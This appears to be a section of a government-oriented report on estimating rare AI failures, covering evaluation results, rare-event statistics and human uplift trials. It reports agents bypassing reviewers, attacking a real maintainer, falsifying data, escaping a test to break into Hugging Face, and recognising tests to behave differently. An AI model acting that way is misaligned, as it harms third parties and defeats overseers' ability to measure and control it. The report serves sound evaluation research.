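
### Other tests of the same models

OpenAI's tests rank its two models in the opposite order. The table compares AISI's September result with figures from OpenAI's system card, one of which comes from Apollo Research.

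| Situation | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated hacking challenges | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Hard hacking problem with an easier, forbidden service nearby | Substantial attack on the service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Barrier at work, such as an "access denied" message | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| Automatic reviewer has rejected a command | Trying again or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
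| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Simulated research task (Apollo Research) | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Replay of 54,218 real coding tasks | Action to which the user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate varies nearly 500-fold, from 0.135% to 64%. Astra does worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in every other row. This may be because a model has many separate tendencies to break rules. Training may teach it to accept that a command has been rejected without teaching it to leave other people's software alone. OpenAI's commercial interest in showing that its new model is safer is a less likely explanation, because Apollo's result agrees with OpenAI's and the system card includes an early version of AISI's unfavourable finding.

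An official could therefore use real data to tell Congress that Astra is more likely than its predecessor to escape control, or less likely, but would need to specify the situation each claim applies to.

Of these tests, the replay of real coding tasks is the closest to ordinary use. OpenAI took past tasks that its own employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had each model redo that turn. Another AI model simulated the results of any commands. A monitor graded the model's behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4, or about one level 3 flag per 1,600 tasks. The 95% interval is roughly one in 1,100 to one in 2,300 if the tasks are independent.

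Because the tasks were real, nobody had to guess how often tempting situations arise. But the tasks came from one company's staff, whose work may differ from that of outside customers, and each model completed only the last turn. The monitor judged behaviour by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing a larger share of misbehaviour.

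### Wording, difficulty and permission

Small changes to a test can greatly change its result. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to overstep in early testing and added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 52% of runs (26 of 50) to 8% (4 of 49). OpenAI reported that, in the earlier version of the test, clearer limits on internet access reduced the behaviour from 12% of runs (60 of 499) to 0.4% (2 of 500).

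The two versions of AISI's test also gave different results before anybody clarified the rules. Astra's rate more than doubled, from 12% in the earlier version to 29% in the later one, after AISI had made the simulation more realistic and changed other details.

Giving reasons can also help. In Apollo's research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. In OpenAI's office tasks, a written policy on when to ask for approval reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%.

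Clear information that a real person is involved does not always stop a model from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the July incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Such a limit would usually appear in the user's instructions, where it might have more effect.

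The team also asked Mythos 5 whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside its task. After about four edits it usually answered yes, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. Asking a model what it would consider wrong takes far less time than running it for hours, but the answers do not predict its behaviour well enough to replace the runs.

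An agent has more reason to break the rules when a task is hard to solve legitimately. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, although some agents in July broke the rules even when they had the information needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI's simulation usually starts after a long series of failures, and OpenAI deliberately chose hacking problems that its models could rarely solve. Such tests should overstate the rate of rule-breaking in everyday work if most everyday tasks have an easy legitimate solution.

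The result also depends on who answers when an agent asks for permission. In the ten scenarios where Astra most often overstepped, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval. A human supervisor who answered "no" would presumably have prevented some of the attacks. The measured rate is more relevant to agents that run unattended, which often receive the same kind of automatic reply. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so a supervisor waiting for questions could not have stopped them.

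### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the term comes from Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that frontier models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts that resembled real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability. Testers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, or ask the model after a run what the run was for.

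In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that how often a model's reasoning mentioned being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6%. A year later, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% when it reasoned at greatest length. These rates depend heavily on how artificial the test looks. In OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra's rate was 9.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2.8%. In the original conversations, the rate was 0.76%.

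Estimates of how often a model recognises a test also depend on the method of measurement. In AISI's supply-chain test, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted the idea, which would make 45% too high, but 2% could be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

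A model that detects that its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the measured rate too low. The rate can also be too high, because a model may attack if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and that there will be no real victims.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of test runs and recognises in half of all runs that it is being tested. Its violation rate when unaware of the test could be as high as 20% or as low as zero. The rate is 20% if the agent always follows the rule when it recognises the test, because every violation then comes from the other half of the runs, and zero if it breaks the rule only when it recognises the test.

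The same arithmetic applies to AISI's November results. Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% of runs its chain of thought included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. The attacks could include all of the remaining 11% of runs or none of them, so these totals are consistent with any attack rate from 0% to 100% in runs without such a statement. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and made such statements in fewer than 10%, so its corresponding rate must be between about 56% and 67%. These limits don't account for any suspicions the models didn't write in their chain of thought, or for the milder suspicion that outside services such as GitHub were simulated, which most of the models considered in a majority of runs.

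Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but their chains of thought mentioned a test of their conduct much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the drop in attacks came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given its awareness of being tested and the short testing period. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

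Testers can limit the comparison to runs in which the model wrote no remark about being tested. When OpenAI did this for its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. This is some reassurance, although either model may have recognised a test without writing so. Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, and its behaviour then moved closer to what they would expect in real use. A programme would need access to the model's weights or help from the developer to do the same.

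### Are the models only playing a part?

A broader objection is that staged scenarios measure role-play. Language models learn from text that includes many stories, and an impossible task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut looks like the start of one. On this view, a model that attacks is continuing the story in the most fitting way, and the attack rate mainly reflects how the testers wrote the scenario. AISI's simulation is especially open to this objection because AI models wrote the scenarios and made up the results of the agent's commands.

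The best reply is that agents have since done similar things on real networks. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July was a real person, although the agent called its targets "personas". Anthropic describes four incidents in which it told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Even if Claude was playing a part, its actions reached real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

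These events show that the behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but they are weaker support for the measured rates. AISI modelled its supply-chain test on the July incident, so the resemblance between the two doesn't show that the test can predict real incidents. The incidents at AISI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also all began in cybersecurity tests, where the agents had orders to attack something, so they don't show how often an agent would behave this way during other work.

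A model's statement that its surroundings are fake may also be an excuse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra correctly identified some errors in the simulation but invented others. It declared one string fake for being 63 characters long, when the string had the correct 64. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the July maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would permit the attack, which was that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat violations as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing is real. A programme could follow that advice and still publish separate counts for runs with and without such statements, to show how much of the rate depends on them.

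## How far can test results be extended to rare events?

GPT-5.5 attempted no attack in about 500 runs of AISI's simulated supply-chain test, but its true attack rate may not be zero. A system that attacked once in every 1,000 runs on average would have about a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without an attack. The incidents that worry governments most are rare, so many government tests will record none, and officials need to know how high the true rate could still be.

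### The rule of three

As before, the chance that n independent runs all pass without an incident is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of an incident in one run. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

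In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because none of their patients had been seriously harmed. The rule works for samples of more than about 30. The last column of the table applies it to a system that runs a million times a day.

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Incidents a day that would still fit |
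|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | up to 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | up to 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without an incident. If one incident occurs, testers need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. Short chatbot answers are cheap enough to make this possible, but long agent runs are not. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy is $168, and at that price 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

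### How far prior belief decides the answer

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate, but not the probability that the rate lies below it. To calculate that probability, analysts need a prior, which is a distribution of belief about the rate before the test. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the test result.

The table shows what five analysts with different priors should conclude from the same 10,000 clean runs, again for a system that does a million runs a day.

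| Belief before the test | Expected incidents a day | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely | 100 | 99% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default that favours rates near 0% and 100% | 50 | 90% |
| The rate is equally likely to be in any tenfold range from one in a billion up to 1 | 9 | 42% |
| 50% chance that the system never does it; otherwise as in the third row | 3 | 15% |
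| 50% chance that the system never does it; otherwise as in the first row | 0.01 | 0.01% |

The answers range from near certainty to one in 10,000. All five analysts agree that the rate is almost certainly below 0.1%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced an incident in the test. They disagree about rates well below one in 10,000, where the test provides almost no evidence and their estimates depend almost entirely on their priors.

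The last row looks the most reassuring, but it makes the odd assumption that a system which ever misbehaves probably does so often. Under that assumption, 10,000 clean runs are strong evidence that the system never misbehaves. The first row is far too pessimistic for most serious incidents, because it gives a 99% chance, before any testing, that the system misbehaves in more than 1% of runs. The third and fourth rows seem more sensible for an AI system, but a developer and a critic could each defend one of them, and their answers differ almost threefold. If a programme published one of these percentages without its prior, it would mostly be reporting the opinion it held before testing.

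### The limits of testing safety-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is less strict than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

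In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

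Programmers usually fix the bugs they find, so the failure rate falls during testing. One possible shortcut is to fit a curve to this decline and extend it. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

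Littlewood and Strigini explain that each successive fix improves a program less, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those left rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

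Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program, written by different people, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

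Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test could show that versions fail independently at the level aviation needs. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and two failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A government that used one AI model to monitor another would have the same difficulty, even if different companies had trained the two models.

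Neither pair of researchers rejected testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought it could establish modest reliability if the test cases were statistically representative of real use. They also accepted evidence about a system's structure and good engineering practice, and thought that combining these sources would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, though not one failure in a billion hours. In a later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, they called for more rigorous use of evidence about how developers built a system.

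Butler and Finelli thought the only honest options were to relax the requirement or to stop claiming that experiments could verify it. The main alternative to experiment is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system for them, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting components. Frontier systems fit these conditions poorly because nobody has a complete specification of what it means for an agent to stay within its operator's intentions, and a model's weights interact in far too many ways to list.

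The limits on testing are less severe for AI than for aircraft, for two reasons. First, many useful claims about AI are much weaker than the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours, and a large test can measure a rate of one in 100,000 runs. Second, Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that people rarely use but can test quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could meet the aviation standard in 16 days. An AI system that a grid operator consulted once a month might qualify, but a popular coding agent would not, because its customers would use it far more often in a week than any government could test it.

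### Making rare failures common enough to count

Testers can get more information from each run by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose testers alter a model so that it gives a harmful answer to a request in 20% of samples, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original model's probability of a harmful answer is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. In practice the ratio differs from answer to answer, so testers calculate it for each one and take an average.

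Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested two methods of estimating these probabilities on small models. One searched for inputs that led to a rare output and corrected for the search. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extended it. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search method did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but only for a very narrow event, in which the model's first choice for the next token is one particular token.

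*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by AISI, applied importance sampling to harmful answers. The paper first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered each of 313 harmful requests once, choosing the most likely token at every step, and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

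They then made unsafe versions of five models by adding a fixed pattern to each model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. Sampling from these versions and correcting the results took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as brute force and gave about the same estimates. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples in which the event never occurred would only have shown that the probability was below 0.6%.

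The estimates depended heavily on wording. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated 5-in-a-trillion chance of answering one question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a reworded version with much the same meaning, the estimate was 0.15%, or 300 million times as high. The lower figure is far too small to check by brute force, but rewording also changed the estimates for many other questions by factors of hundreds or thousands. An estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the subject.

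This method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from small models that do not reason at length. Extending it to agents may be hard because the correction multiplies a ratio for every token. Small differences between the two models therefore compound, and an agent's run can contain tens of millions of tokens.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous requests

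Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic-led study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict the worst response to many thousands of requests from a test with only a few hundred.

Researchers measured the probability that the model would respond to each test request with the behaviour in question, then tracked how the highest probability grew as they added requests. Extreme-value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

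Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 works once in a million tries, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these rates are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and about −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and found none that worked more than once in 10,000 tries should then expect one of 100,000 requests in real use to work about once in 60.

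Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 requests and predicted the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some of the misses were very large, so the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the danger more than twice as often.

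To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would produce the keyword more than half the time.

An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 50 would be poor for a known rate, but it can still be useful when tests have found no failures. A developer could learn that a failure absent from its tests will probably appear within a week of release. The larger doubt is whether the method works far beyond the test data. The team never predicted further than three orders of magnitude, although it thought the method could do so. Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, as they saw little reason to believe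 that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones.

### Replaying real use

The supply-chain scenarios and the chemical requests came from AI models instructed to produce difficult cases. OpenAI's alternative is to replay real conversations with a new model, as it did with coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such replays predict what happens after release.

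Before each release, the researchers took ChatGPT conversations and had the new model answer a randomly chosen user message in each. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last of these, GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the results.

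The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. In 13 cases, a rate changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in seven.

For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in the categories whose rates changed a lot. It also made one very large error. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. A regulator with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model based on the forecast, then found it well over the limit in use. The team traced most of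 the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, replay's worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

Replay can still miss rare events. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least one answer in 35,000. This threshold is about seven times the limit from the rule of three, because the team wanted to see at least ten examples and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that their audit would recognise anything that appeared ten times. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that handled a billion conversations a day.

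Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and websites. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the results of those actions in about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one in each pair, and did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, but only for the last turn of each session.

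Governments rarely have access to private conversations. When the team replayed a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside tester could therefore get a rough estimate for chatbots, but the team did not test whether public data would work for agents.

Replay is very useful because anyone with the real figures can score the forecast within weeks. But all the behaviours in this study were common enough to count after release, so success with them does not show that the method could forecast an event nobody has seen.

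### Where the assumptions fail

These methods all use a sample to draw conclusions about cases outside it, and they share four assumptions. Some of these assumptions fail when agents affect each other or share a cause of failure, and all four can fail when someone is trying to make the system misbehave.

| Assumption | Agents that share a cause or act together | Deliberate attackers |
|---|---|---|
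| Runs are independent | Fails | Fails, because attackers reuse what works |
| Test conditions match real use | Fails if testers run agents one at a time | Fails, because attackers choose unusual conditions |
| The system stays the same | Fails after an update, which reaches every copy at once | Fails if attackers can modify the model |
| Nobody is searching for the failure | Fails if agents look for gaps and tell each other | Fails by definition |

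Test runs provide less evidence when their outcomes share a cause. AISI's 500 supply-chain runs covered 100 scenarios, each run five times. If all five runs of a scenario ended the same way, the test would provide only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit for GPT-5.5 would be 3% instead of 0.6%. If 10,000 runs came in batches of 50 that succeeded or failed together, the limit would rise from 0.03% to 1.5%.

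Agents that act together raise a different problem, because a group may do things that no single agent would. OpenAI's agents worked as a group when they broke into Hugging Face. A million clean runs of agents working alone would include no runs of a group. To estimate a rate for groups of 1,000 agents, testers would have to count each group as one run. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would then require 3,000 clean runs, which would need 3 million agents.

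Tests that differ from real use can miss a failure completely. Suppose one real task in 1,000 involves an old server with no access controls, and an agent oversteps its limits in 1% of those tasks. At a million tasks a day, there would be 10 incidents a day. If the test set has no such server, the testers will never see these incidents, however many runs they add.

Real-world conditions also keep changing after a model is released. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions during this period, which may explain part of the variation.

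The fourth assumption can fail even without an outside attacker. An agent working on a hard task tries one approach after another, so it may find a gap in its restrictions that random inputs would almost never hit. Every method based on counting would fail if an agent recognised tests and misbehaved only outside them.

The frequency of a failure in ordinary use has little to do with the danger from attackers. Suppose a certain phrase gets past a model's safeguards and appears by chance in one request in 10 million. A test of 3 million ordinary requests would miss it about 74% of the time. An attacker who found the phrase could use it in every request and post it online, and the failure rate among people who knew it would be close to 100%.

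Extreme-value forecasts come closest to covering attackers, because the requests that Jones and colleagues used were attempts to get dangerous information. But each request was independent of the ones before it, so the forecasts apply to someone who sends thousands of requests from the same generator and never learns from a refusal. Replayed conversations have a similar gap, since they contain attacks designed for the previous model and attackers will change their methods once they have tried the new one.

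## How much does a system help an attacker?

In the invented chain for weaponisation, an AI system doubled an attacker's chance of success, from 1% to 2%. Researchers measure this increase, called uplift, by giving a system to one group of people, withholding it from another, and comparing how many succeed. If 30% succeed with the system and 20% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Testing the system alone doesn't measure uplift, because the system's answers may be no better than what a search engine would have found, or the user may not understand them.

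A good trial assigns people to groups at random. AISI reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, but determined people probably both ask more questions and work harder at the bench. Random assignment spreads determined people roughly evenly between the groups.

The control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI services blocked. Both groups attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills to the harmful one. Researchers define success beforehand so that they can't pick a flattering measure later, and the people who mark the results shouldn't know who had the AI system.

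The result applies only to people like those who took part. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money and materials to a partly built ladder to which AI adds rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to someone without centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

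Earlier hands-on studies in biology laboratories were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

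The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants got safety training and four hours of practice with AI tools, but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out a procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
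| Grew the cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference among regular attenders is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out, and growing cells was only one of several tasks the team tested.

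The AI group was also ahead at all but one of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, the exception being the last step of assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful source, probably because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

### What the null result rules out

The observed ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI tools could therefore have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

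The result is more informative about absolute rates. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 19% of novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Four of the 77 novices in the AI group succeeded, which fits a true rate of up to about 13%, so the trial rules out both predictions for that group. But the ratios those predictions imply, 2.1 and 2.3, are still inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The result was therefore surprising mainly because so few novices succeeded, with or without AI.

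After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helped at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But together with the AI group's lead at nearly every step, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

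The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether they made a rare few far more capable. If AI did this for one novice in 100, a group of 77 would contain no such person about 46% of the time.

### Would newer models help more?

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, an American research institute, went back through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why so few had succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set before starting lab work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them produced the right DNA,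 which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of laboratory skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% for all 56.

If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work, but it shows how much the result could depend on the quality of the advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written questions better.

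A benchmark analysis, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Neither study shows that novices would succeed more often with 2026 models, but together they make it unsafe to apply the 2025 result to current systems. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models.

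Developers release new models faster than researchers can complete trials. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers do before each release. That would work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for one it cannot recall.

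Governments could afford these trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and is meant partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Finding suitable people to run the trials may be harder than funding them. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much more difficult than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

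Expert teams may be more dangerous users than novices. In August 2026 researchers announced that they had used specialised AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that the project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so a trial with novices would not have measured how much those models helped.

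### Trials on computers

People gain much more from AI when they can finish the whole task at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. The models were from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference between the trials.

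Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favour the novices. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so some novices must have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate what more practised users could achieve.

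AISI tested a task closer to laboratory work, though still only in writing. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that success was 4.7 times as likely. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. The AI group's odds would then have been about 1.18, which is a 54% chance of success, or 2.7 times the internet group's chance.

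AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial on cyberattacks, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people of varying skill three simulated attacks to attempt. Half the participants had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds.

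AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think this reflects a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. A risk model should therefore allow for more people getting started, even if AI adds little to the later steps. The participants also faced safeguards, unlike those in the laboratory trial. Half of the AI group met refusals, and about a fifth of the group had to ask at least three more times.

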